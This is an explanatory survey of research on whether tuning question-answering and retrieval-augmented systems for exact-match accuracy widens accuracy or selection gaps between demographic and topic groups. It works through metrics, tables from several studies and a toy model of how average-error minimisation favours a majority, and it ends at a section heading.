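# Accuracy and group fairness in question-answering systems: does a higher exact-match score bring larger gaps between groups?

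## How answers are scored and what a gap between groups is

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers usually tune and rank these systems by how often the answer matches one that a person wrote beforehand. Some report that raising this score makes a system treat demographic groups more unequally, while others find no link or find that the gap between groups narrows.

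### Answering with and without retrieval

The simplest system is a language model alone, which answers from what it learned from its training text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline with the usual parts. A retriever searches a collection and returns a set of documents, 30 in the paper's experiments. A reranker scores each document against the question and keeps the best five. A generator, which is a language model, then reads the question and those five documents and writes the answer.

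Studies use different pipelines. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, used no reranker and ran the same language models with and without retrieved documents to measure what retrieval contributed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, compared a model without retrieval to five retrieval systems, some of which had a component that compresses the documents or one that decides whether to search.

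All three teams used small open models as generators. Park and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. Wu and colleagues mostly used the same model, with some runs on the 70-billion-parameter version, and Dehghan and McDonald used models with eight and nine billion. The best systems of 2026 are far stronger, and it is unclear how much of what these studies found applies to them.

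### Exact match

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the system's answer, after light normalisation, is identical to an accepted reference answer. It became standard with *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Much of the literature on fairness in question answering uses EM or another accuracy score to measure "utility", meaning how useful the answers are.

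The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, converts the system's answer and the reference to lowercase, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces repeated spaces to one. The answer scores one if the resulting strings are identical and zero otherwise. If a question has several references, the answer only has to match one of them. For example, "The Eiffel Tower." matches the reference "eiffel tower", but "the tower in Paris" does not.

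Exact match marks many correct answers wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking for Beijing's former name. The reference answer is "Peking", so a system that answers "Jicheng", which is also correct, scores zero. When annotators re-marked the answers to 301 questions by hand, the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to give long answers, rose from 12.6% to 71.4%.

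The discrepancy is smaller with recent models but remains. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested several models on 10,000 questions from the second version of the Stanford dataset, about half of which have no answer in the passage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21 by exact match, and 92.81 when unmatched answers were also counted if a separate language model judged that they meant the same as the reference. Further training on the task raised Llama 3 8B from 56.88 to 90.94 by exact match, which put a small model above a frontier one. Part of that gain probably came from learning the dataset's conventions for where an answer starts and ends and when to abstain.

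Normalisation can also make exact match accept wrong answers. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark on clinical nutrition in Indonesian, reports that deleting the article "a" turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so exact match cannot tell them apart. A higher exact-match score therefore does not always mean more right answers, and a study that links the score to gaps between groups may be measuring the effect of a change in phrasing.

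### Three ways a group can enter

Sometimes the group consists of the people a question is about. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, looked for a person first in the answer (Guru Nanak, for "who founded Sikhism?"), then in the question, and last in the title of the source document. They took that person's gender, nationality and profession from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Dehghan and McDonald extended the idea to subjects other than people, grouping Wikipedia articles by popularity, age and other attributes. They worry that a request for an article on rural counties may get a worse response than one on cities, whoever makes the request.

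In other studies, the groups are the candidate answers. Wu and colleagues built questions that name a topic and ask which of two candidates, a man or a woman, is relevant to it. The other options are "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide". They took 48 topics from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, a public test collection for fairness in search, and drew 100 pairs for each, giving 4,800 questions per scenario. A parallel set pairs Europeans with non-Europeans. The study treats women and non-Europeans as the protected groups, meaning those at risk of disadvantage.

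Groups can also be defined by who is asking the question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) puts a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all since superseded, answered a test of common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the questions using the grammatical rules of different dialects, without stating the user's identity. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests both stated identity and dialect to find out whether models react to what users say about themselves or to how they write.

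A finding about one of these does not apply to the others without further argument. A system could answer questions about men and women equally accurately and still name the man whenever it has to choose between a man and a woman. Neither result would show how well it serves speakers of Singaporean English. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between candidates and sets aside work on accuracy for questions about different groups because that work evaluates fairness along another dimension.

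### Measuring a gap

The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in the share of questions a system answers correctly. It suits studies where the questions are about the groups or asked by their members. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered 87.7% correctly in Standard American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English, an accuracy gap of 3.1 percentage points. Dehghan and McDonald call a system equitable when this gap is zero for every pair of groups, although they score accuracy by overlap in wording rather than exact match. They also require that turning on retrieval improve accuracy by the same amount for every group.

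Where the groups are candidates, researchers more often use a selection gap: the difference in how often the system picks the candidate from one group rather than the other, whether or not the pick is correct. Several papers call their version group disparity (GD), with formulas that differ from paper to paper. Park and colleagues have the plainest:

GD = P(z₁) − P(z₂)

Here P(z₁) is the fraction of all questions on which the system names only the candidate from group z₁, and P(z₂) is the corresponding fraction for group z₂. A reply of "Both" counts towards neither fraction.

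Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions for which both candidates, a man and a woman, are relevant. It names only the man 240 times, only the woman 200 times, and replies "Both" 560 times. The selection gap is 4 points in favour of men. The system's accuracy is 56% under Park and colleagues' scoring, which accepts only "Both", and 100% under Wu and colleagues' scoring, which also accepts either name. Under Wu and colleagues' scoring, a system that always named the man would be perfectly accurate and have the widest possible selection gap. Zhao and colleagues add that equal selection is a sensible target for their questions only because both options are equally plausible, and that it is not a rule for questions in general.

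Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group that the system answers least well. It shows how well that group is served, which neither gap does. The measure comes from the wider machine-learning literature, where *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reported that large networks can be highly accurate on average yet consistently fail on atypical groups. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains why it is reported beside the average: large groups dominate a weighted average, so a small group can do badly without changing the average much.

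An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Three systems answer the same test questions, 90% of which are about a majority group and 10% about a minority. This split is realistic, since men appeared in about 92% of the questions that mention people in one set of quiz questions that Gor and colleagues examined.

| System | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
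|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 | 69.5 | 5 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 78.0 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 78.8 | 12 | 68 |

The average for A is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 65 = 69.5, and the others are calculated the same way. A developer who ranks by average accuracy will prefer B to A by 8.5 points, although B gives the minority worse answers and has a gap four times as wide. This happens because a point gained on the majority adds 0.9 to the average, while a point lost on the minority subtracts only 0.1. The average would still rise if a system lost almost nine minority points for each majority point it gained. Weighting the groups equally would narrow B's lead (70 against 67.5) without reversing it, but ranking by worst-group accuracy would put A first.

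System C's gap is more than twice System A's, but C answers both groups more accurately, by 10 points for the majority and 3 for the minority. Someone who looked only at the gap would choose A, even though it is less accurate for both groups.

### What "trade-off" can mean

People who say that accuracy trades off against fairness may be making any of three claims, and these differ a good deal in strength.

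The weakest claim is that more accurate systems happen to have larger gaps. A and B fit that description. Wu and colleagues report an even weaker result, that in each of their eight settings the system with the best exact match was not the one with the best fairness score. *FADE* (2021), a paper on fair prediction, uses "tradeoff" in this sense, for any set of models in which the most accurate model is not the fairest. Wu and colleagues compared six systems, so even if accuracy and fairness were unrelated, the same system would rank first on both only about one time in six.

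A stronger, causal claim is that training or tuning a system for accuracy widens the gap. Wu and colleagues also make this claim, writing that "optimizing for higher accuracy can sometimes exacerbate biases". They suggest that a model may learn patterns from the majority group that raise its score but hurt its performance on the minority group. Comparing finished systems cannot establish this, because the systems may differ in their retrievers, training data or size. Testing the claim requires changing only the factor that raises accuracy and measuring how the gap changes.

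The strongest claim is that the trade-off is forced, meaning that no available system can be fairer without being less accurate. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) define this precisely for prediction models that serve two groups. They measure fairness by the absolute difference between the groups' errors. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on each group's error and on that difference, and strictly better on at least one of these three.

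Once C exists, B is not on the frontier, because C is as accurate for the majority, more accurate for the minority, and has a smaller gap. B therefore doesn't show that high accuracy requires less fairness. C is more accurate than A for both groups, but A has a smaller gap, so if no better system can be built, we have to choose between higher accuracy and a smaller gap. Showing that nobody could build a system better than both is harder than finding A and C.

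Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, a study of property tax assessment, point out that a model short of the frontier can improve in both accuracy and fairness, and that a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. The same holds for accuracy gaps in question answering, since two groups at 100% have no gap between them. Large gaps are still possible at high average accuracy, however. With a minority of 10%, an average accuracy of 95% allows a gap of up to 50 points, and 99% allows up to 10. Perfect accuracy also forces the selection gap to zero when "Both" is the only correct answer, but the gap can take any value when either name is accepted.

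The two sides disagree about which of these claims holds. Wu and colleagues assert that the most accurate systems are not the fairest, and that pursuing accuracy is part of the reason. Smith and colleagues reject the assumption that a trade-off is inherent in prediction generally, and someone who agrees with them can still accept that many accurate systems have wide gaps. The two sides therefore need different evidence. A system like C would refute the claim that B could not have been as accurate without its gap, but it would not show that the tuning that produced B did the minority no harm.

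## The case that pursuing accuracy widens gaps

Wu and colleagues argue that research on RAG has concentrated on raising exact match (EM) and that "focusing solely on improving EM can lead to significant unfairness". Exact match does not measure differences between groups, so a developer who looks only at the ranking will not notice if the top system names men more often than women.

Their evidence is a comparison of six finished systems. Two studies from 2026 support a stronger argument because they change one thing at a time. Dehghan and McDonald compared models with and without retrieval. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, varied how a clinical system retrieves the records of past patients. Retrieval is one of the main ways to make a small model more accurate. If it also widens gaps, a developer who adds it for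 accuracy widens them even without intending to.

### Four scenarios and six methods

Wu and colleagues put their two-candidate questions in four scenarios that differ by which candidates are relevant to the topic. The irrelevant candidates come from the lists for other topics, so a man who is a right answer for one topic can be a wrong answer for another.

| Scenario | Man | Woman | Accepted answers |
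|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | relevant | relevant | the man, the woman or "Both" |
| S2 | irrelevant | irrelevant | "Neither" |
| S3 | irrelevant | relevant | the woman |
| S4 | relevant | irrelevant | the man |

The location version puts a European in the man's place and a non-European in the woman's. Two versions of four scenarios make eight settings.

S1 and S2 give no reason to prefer either candidate, so any consistent preference for one group comes from the system, not the questions. Park and colleagues later adapted the design for the same reason, using questions with several correct answers, all of them people.

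Wu and colleagues show how retrieval could make a model lean toward one group, using the example of two agronomists, Hana Meisel and Theodor Bergmann. Without retrieval, the model answers "Both". After the search returns two passages about Meisel and one about Bergmann, the model answers "Hana Meisel". Exact match still counts this as correct, since S1 accepts either name. But if retrieval shifted answers toward women more often than toward men, the system would have a selection gap.

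The team ran six methods on these questions:

- Zero-Shot is the language model alone.
- Naive passes the retrieved documents to the model unchanged.
- Selective-Context compresses the documents first, keeping the most informative parts.
- SKR decides for each question whether to search at all.
- FLARE searches while the model is writing, at points where the model has low confidence in its next words.
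- Iter-RetGen alternates between searching and writing, so that each draft answer guides the next search.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote the answers for all six. The retriever was E5-base-v2, which compares texts by meaning and not only by shared words. It returned five Wikipedia documents, each cut to its first 100 words.

Wu and colleagues excluded methods whose developers had fine-tuned them on particular benchmarks. This prevents a method from scoring higher because it was trained on similar data. It also means that the six methods differ in design, not in how much they were optimised for a high exact-match score.

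### How the study measures disparity

For S1, let W be the number of questions on which the system names only the woman, M the number on which it names only the man, and B the number on which it replies "Both". Group disparity is then

GD(S1) = (W − M) / (W + M + B)

All three replies are correct in S1, so the denominator is the number of correct answers, where Park and colleagues use the number of questions. In S2 neither candidate is relevant, and the formula becomes

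GD(S2) = (W − M) / (W + M)

Here W and M both count mistakes. The result shows whether the system names women or men more often when it wrongly names one candidate, but not how often it makes that mistake. A system that wrongly names 60 women and 40 men gets the same 0.2 as one that wrongly names 600 women and 400 men.

S3 and S4 mirror each other, so Wu and colleagues compare them with a version of equalized odds (EO), a criterion from research on classifiers that requires equal rates of right and wrong decisions across groups. They calculate two differences:

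EO(S3, S4) = share of S3 questions on which the system names the woman − share of S4 questions on which it names the man

EO(S4, S3) = share of S4 questions on which the system names the woman − share of S3 questions on which it names the man

The first is the accuracy gap between questions whose answer is a woman and questions whose answer is a man. The second compares mistakes. For all four measures, zero means no difference, a positive value favours women or non-Europeans, and a negative value favours men or Europeans.

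### The most accurate method is never the fairest

These are the results for gender in S1, ordered by accuracy. The middle columns give the share of correct answers that name only one candidate.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Only the man (%) | Only the woman (%) | GD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 90.46 | 24.23 | 22.04 | −2.19 |
| SKR | 88.98 | 23.02 | 21.87 | −1.15 |
| Iter-RetGen | 88.77 | 25.89 | 28.28 | +2.39 |
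| Selective-Context | 88.23 | 25.24 | 26.07 | +0.83 |
| Zero-Shot | 87.63 | 22.16 | 20.66 | −1.50 |
| FLARE | 81.17 | 15.86 | 13.89 | −1.98 |

A developer who ranked these methods by exact match would pick Naive, which has a gap of 2.19 points in favour of men. Selective-Context has the smallest gap, 0.83 points in favour of women, but its exact match is 2.2 points lower than Naive's. The other methods fit this pattern less well. Iter-RetGen has the widest gap but middling accuracy, while FLARE is by far the least accurate and has a gap close to Naive's.

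The mismatch at the top occurs in every setting. In the next table, the gap is GD for S1 and S2, EO(S3, S4) for S3, and EO(S4, S3) for S4.

| Setting | Most accurate | Exact match (%) | Gap (points) | Fairest | Exact match (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, S1 | Naive | 90.5 | −2.19 | Selective-Context | 88.2 | +0.83 |
| Gender, S2 | FLARE | 65.7 | +14.50 | SKR | 35.4 | +3.37 |
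| Gender, S3 | Zero-Shot | 48.5 | +0.57 | Iter-RetGen | 47.8 | +0.18 |
| Gender, S4 | Naive | 48.0 | +0.08 | SKR | 47.8 | −0.02 |
| Location, S1 | Naive | 89.0 | −2.94 | Selective-Context | 86.6 | −0.12 |
| Location, S2 | FLARE | 65.3 | +7.65 | Zero-Shot | 54.9 | +0.81 |
| Location, S3 | Zero-Shot | 48.7 | +12.08 | SKR | 42.2 | +0.22 |
| Location, S4 | Naive | 46.1 | −0.18 | Selective-Context | 44.5 | +0.06 |

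Wu and colleagues infer from this a trade-off between utility and fairness. In some settings the fairer method is much less accurate. For gender in S2, replacing FLARE with SKR would cut the gap from 14.50 to 3.37 points but lower exact match by 30 points. For location in S3, replacing Zero-Shot with SKR would nearly close a 12-point gap but lower exact match by 6.5 points, although exact match in S4 would rise by 5.4.

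They also argue that accuracy rankings are more stable than fairness rankings. In each scenario, the same method has the highest exact match for gender and for location, and in S2 all six methods rank in the same order for both. But the fairest method differs between gender and location in three of the four scenarios. Testing these methods on one group attribute therefore gives a good idea of which will be most accurate on another, but not of which will be fairest. Wu and colleagues write that "optimizing for utility does not guarantee improved fairness".

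The table supports that sentence well but gives much less support to the claim that pursuing accuracy widens the gaps. Even if accuracy and fairness were unrelated, there would be a (5/6)⁸, or about 23%, chance that no method came first on both in any of eight independent settings. Some of the mismatches are also tiny. For gender in S4, the gaps of 0.08 and 0.02 points amount to about four questions and one question out of 4,800.

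The gaps also do not consistently run against the groups that Wu and colleagues call protected. For gender in S2, all six methods favour women, by between 3.37 and 22.48 points. The 12-point gap for location in S3 also favours the protected group, since Zero-Shot is right 48.7% of the time when the answer is a non-European and 36.6% of the time when the answer is a European. These differences in treatment are real, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the methods gain accuracy by favouring the majority.

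### The same model with and without retrieval

Dehghan and McDonald ran two generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, first alone and then with ten documents from one of three retrievers. The retrievers were BM25, which matches keywords, and two neural models, SPLADE and Contriever. Since the generator and the task stay the same, a change in the gap must come from adding the documents.

The tasks are fairly different from ordinary question answering. The model either writes a Wikipedia article given its title (article generation) or writes the title given the article (title generation). The retrieved documents appear in the prompt as finished examples of the task, and the model continues the pattern.

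Exact match would be useless for whole articles, so they score the output with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that occurs in both the output and the original text in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version doubles the length of that series and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose the original reads "Lake Agnes is a lake in Alberta" and the model writes "Lake Agnes is a small lake in northern Alberta". The nine-word output contains all seven words of the original in order, so the score is 14/16, or 87.5 on a scale of 100, while exact match would be zero. A high score shows similar wording, so an article that states the same facts in other words could score poorly.

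Dehghan and McDonald grouped articles by popularity, age, the age of the topic, and the first letter of the title. Each of these four categories has four groups, such as low, medium-low, medium-high and high popularity. To cover the groups evenly, they took one article for each combination of groups that occurred in their data, which gave 159 articles on cities, 144 on geography and 245 on military history. The study can show that retrieval helps some subjects more than others, but it does not measure how a system treats demographic groups such as women or ethnic minorities.

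Retrieval raised the average score. On articles about cities, Llama's score rose from 21.8 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the retriever, and Gemma's rose from 23.5 to between 28.6 and 29.3. The gains on military history were smaller, at most 4.8 points for Llama and 2.1 for Gemma.

The range between groups (the highest group average minus the lowest) often grew as well. When BM25 supplied Gemma with documents for geography articles, the range across popularity groups rose from 8.3 to 20.8 points, which is large given that average scores on the other two topics never reached 30. For geography articles, the range widened with both models and all three retrievers when articles were grouped by popularity, age or alphabetical order, a total of 18 comparisons.

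This is the best evidence for the position, because one change both raised the average and widened the gaps. But the range also widened across the alphabetical groups, which work as a rough control because there is no obvious reason for retrieval to favour subjects whose titles start with particular letters. With 144 articles, each group has about 36 on average, so a few articles that gain a great deal from retrieval can move a group's average by several points. Some of the widening for popularity probably has the same cause. The range also does not show which group is at the bottom, or whether its answers got worse.

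In title generation, by contrast, adding retrieval mostly narrowed the range. On geography, it narrowed the range in 18 of 24 comparisons and widened it in 6. Another 24 comparisons, from the other topics, also split 18 to 6. Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval amplifies disparities in most cases, which fits their results for articles far better than those for titles. One plausible reason is that a title usually appears in the article itself, so once the examples show what kind of answer is wanted, the model can copy the title whatever group the article belongs to.

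To explain the gaps, Dehghan and McDonald measured three things for each group of documents. Exposure is the average number of the ten retrieved documents that come from the group. Utility is how much the score rises when the model receives one document from the group instead of none, with any drop counted as zero. Attribution is how often a separate language model classifies a document from the group as supporting the output. All three can correlate strongly with a group's accuracy or its gain from retrieval, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. But each category has only four groups, so a strong correlation can easily arise by chance.

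### Demographic groups in clinical and spoken questions

Lunardi and colleagues address the question more directly because they measured both accuracy and the treatment of demographic groups in the same multiple-choice test. They had Llama 3.1 8B read a patient's discharge summary and pick the patient's main procedure from four options. They used BM25 to find similar past patients and listed those patients' procedures in the prompt. The test used 4,485 summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients.

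They worry that a system that mostly retrieves the records of white, male or well-insured patients could do well on average but miss procedures that are more common in other groups. They therefore measured exposure by comparing each group's share of the retrieved records with its share of the whole collection. Their measure is zero when the two shares match and rises towards one as they diverge.

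Without retrieval, the model answered 80% of the questions correctly. Accuracy peaked at 92% with five retrieved records and fell to about 90% with larger sets. Exposure was also most uneven with five records. The measure of unevenness was 0.324 for gender and 0.172 for ethnicity with five records, compared with 0.221 and 0.052 with 100. A developer who tuned the number of records for accuracy would therefore have chosen the setting with the most uneven exposure.

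Lunardi and colleagues also tried choosing records partly at random, which made exposure more even but lowered accuracy. With five records, going from little randomness to a lot reduced accuracy from 87% to 78% for men and from 89% to 80% for women, so the most random version lost the whole benefit of retrieval. The trade-off between accuracy and even exposure therefore appears within a single system as its designers adjust it.

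Part of the effect is arithmetic, because five records can rarely match the gender mix of a collection in which 57% of patients are men, even if the retriever ignores gender, while 100 records can come close. A retriever that tended to fetch men's records for men and women's records for women would also score badly on exposure, although this need not harm either group.

The system consulted some groups' records more than others', but its accuracy differed very little between groups. With ordinary retrieval, the accuracy gap was about one percentage point or less for gender, ethnicity, religion and insurance, however many records the system retrieved, and most of these gaps were not statistically significant.

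Pursuing accuracy can widen gaps when the retrieved text is itself prejudiced. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation*, Zhang et al. (2026) controlled how much stereotyped material the document collection contained and tested several models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. They tested in English, Japanese and Chinese and covered gender, race, age and religion. The answers often showed more bias than the documents did, even when the model had little bias without them. A developer who adds a large, unfiltered collection to improve accuracy risks this. But the experiment varied the content of the documents, so it does not show that a more accurate system is more biased.

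There is little evidence on newer commercial models, and it does not follow the pattern. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) compares two voice models on spoken questions in four accents. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered 94.6% correctly in a General American accent and 89.8% in a Mandarin accent, a gap of 4.8 points. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 scored 93.8% and 88.1%, a gap of 5.7 points. The Google model was more accurate for every accent and had the narrower gap, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

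A much larger rise in accuracy also left the gap almost unchanged in *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' hospital records. Between two of its set-ups, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 69.9% on questions about women and from 20.5% to 67.5% on questions about men, so the gap went from 2.0 to 2.4 points. The difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant, but the questions concern only 43 patients, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

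## Why majority patterns can dominate what a system learns

Wu and colleagues, citing Gao and Shah (2019), suggest that models learn majority patterns because these raise the score, but they did not test this. The suggestion rests on the general fact that minimising a model's average error favours the larger of two groups when the model cannot fit both.

### One setting for two groups

Imagine a voice assistant with a single setting, the number of seconds it waits after a user stops talking before it answers. A wait of a suits the majority, who make up a share p of users. A wait of b suits the minority, who pause for longer between sentences. Everyone gets the same wait, θ. If a user's error is the squared distance between θ and the wait that suits them, the average error is

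L(θ) = p(θ − a)² + (1 − p)(θ − b)²

The average is lowest where its derivative is zero:

2p(θ − a) + 2(1 − p)(θ − b) = 0

θ = pa + (1 − p)b

Let d be the distance between a and b. This setting is (1 − p)d away from the majority's ideal and pd away from the minority's, so the majority's error is (1 − p)²d² and the minority's is p²d². With p = 0.9, these are 0.01d² and 0.81d². If the ideal wait is one second for the majority and two seconds for the minority, the assistant waits 1.1 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds too long for the majority and 0.9 seconds too short for the minority.

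Halfway between a and b, both errors are 0.25d². A small step from there towards a lowers the majority's error by about as much as it raises the minority's, but nine times as many people benefit, so the average falls. Each further step helps the majority less and hurts the minority more, because squared error changes faster at greater distances. The average reaches its minimum when the setting is nine times as far from b as from a.

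A developer who minimised the worst group's error instead would stay halfway, since a move in either direction pushes one group's error above 0.25d².

| Goal | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.01d² | 0.81d² | 0.09d² | 0.80d² |
| Lowest worst-group error | 0.25d² | 0.25d² | 0.25d² | 0 |

Closing the gap nearly triples the average error. This trade-off is unavoidable here because there is only one setting, and every step that narrows the gap raises the average error. When the average error is lowest, the gap is (2p − 1)d², so it grows with the majority's share, p, and with the difference between what the groups need, d.

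*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of two-group example to show that the choice of error measure matters. If the error is the distance instead of its square, each step towards *a* helps nine people for every one it hurts, and by the same amount, all the way to *a*. The average error is therefore lowest at *a*, which is exactly what the majority needs, and the minority's needs don't affect the result.

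Exact match has a similar effect because it gives no credit for near misses. Suppose 90% of the people who ask "What number do I call in an emergency?" need 911 and 10% need 999. A system that must give one number scores highest by always answering "911", which is wrong for everyone who needs 999.

### When the conflict disappears

If the assistant has two settings and can recognise which group is speaking, it can wait for time a with the majority and time b with the minority. Both errors are then zero, so the same model has the lowest average error and the lowest worst-group error. Similarly, a system can always give the right emergency number if people name their country when they ask.

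This also holds when no available model is perfectly accurate. Let A be the lowest error that any available model achieves on the majority, and B the lowest that any achieves on the minority. No model can have an average error below pA + (1 − p)B. If a single model achieves both A and B, it has the lowest possible average error for any p, and no other model has a lower error on either group. A gap between the groups can remain if the minority's questions are harder, but minimising the average error did not cause it.

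Language models have billions of parameters, so they can often fit both the majority and the minority, and higher average accuracy need not come at the minority's expense. Researchers have described four ways in which majority patterns could still dominate, involving rare facts, shortcuts, users who leave, and systems that decline to answer. Only the evidence on rare facts comes mainly from question answering.

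### Facts that training text rarely mentions

Language models learn by predicting text, so a fact that appears in 10,000 documents affects training far more often than one that appears in ten. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect on exact match. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to over 55%.

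People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest linked documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents they had linked to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many linked documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the model mostly got them wrong anyway. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the linked documents they checked by hand were relevant, but the experiment is good evidence that frequency in the training text improves recall.

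In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across 14,000 questions, measuring each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

Newer models have learned far more rare facts but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model also answered questions about it in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played there). These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without extended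 reasoning, for facts from the most and least viewed fifths of pages:

| | Popular facts (%) | Rare facts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled, among those stored | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |

Models can also leave out one version of a fact when sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models about facts with two documented versions, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model gave both versions for only 52.4% of questions. Models gave both more often when the less common version appeared in more documents, but this is a correlation, and the documents came from a public collection of web text, not the models' own training data. Exact match would not penalise a model for giving only one version if the reference list included both.

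None of these studies compares demographic groups. For a system to do worse on a group, facts about that group must be rarer in the text, and this isn't always true of a small group. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) compares women and men on two lists of prizewinners. Women make up only 5% of the Nobel list, but they average 260% more search results than the men, and GPT models recalled them better. Among Oscar-winning actors, women have 17% fewer search results than men, and the models recalled them less well.

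Differences between countries are much larger. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests models on notable events in 22 countries, reports that accuracy for 12 countries is at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. Average accuracy also rises with gross domestic product (rank correlation 0.73). *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with list answers, reports the lowest scores on African and Asian content for every model family and size. This content contributes little to the overall score, so a developer who tuned for that score would gain little by improving answers about these regions. Similarly, in the one-setting example, a step towards the minority barely affects the average.

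*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly about population and health statistics. In English, the models averaged 20% for Nigeria and 49–50% for the other two countries. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions but no more than 29% on the Nigerian ones.

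Afolabi and colleagues argue that a country's prominence online can't explain this, because the models did about equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom, although there is far more online about the United States. But performance may depend on how often a particular statistic appears rather than how often the country does. Afolabi and colleagues took 81 of the Nigerian answers from a single survey report. When they extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics.

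The study also varied the language of the questions, so it covers differences between the people who ask as well as between the countries they ask about. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on questions about Britain and America. Yorùbá speakers got better answers about Britain and America than about Nigeria, but they were further behind English speakers on those two countries because the models' English scores were higher there to begin with.

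Unequal frequency in the training data is enough to leave an accuracy gap between groups. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, for facts that follow no pattern, every training method has a minimum error rate that depends on the share of facts seen exactly once in training. A group with more facts seen only once should therefore get more wrong answers whatever the method, although the theorem does not mention groups.

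Pursuing accuracy widens the gap only if the added accuracy goes mainly to facts that are already common. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, larger models made most of their gains on popular subjects. Adding more web text may have the same effect. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so another collection of the same kind would mostly repeat the imbalance.

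Other ways of raising accuracy help rare facts more. When Calderon and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering, its recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Retrieval can have the same effect. Mallen and colleagues gave a small model one retrieved paragraph per question, and it did better than GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. Retrieval sometimes made large models worse on popular subjects, because the retrieved paragraph was misleading.

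This only works if the search finds the right document. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% or more when researchers supplied the document that settles a claim, and large differences between regions when they did not. Access to Wikipedia did not help overall, and Llama 3.3's accuracy fell most on claims about Africa, where it was already lowest. Dehghan and McDonald found that retrieval often widened the range between popular and unpopular topics, which also shows that it doesn't reliably favour rare subjects.

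### Shortcuts that work for the majority

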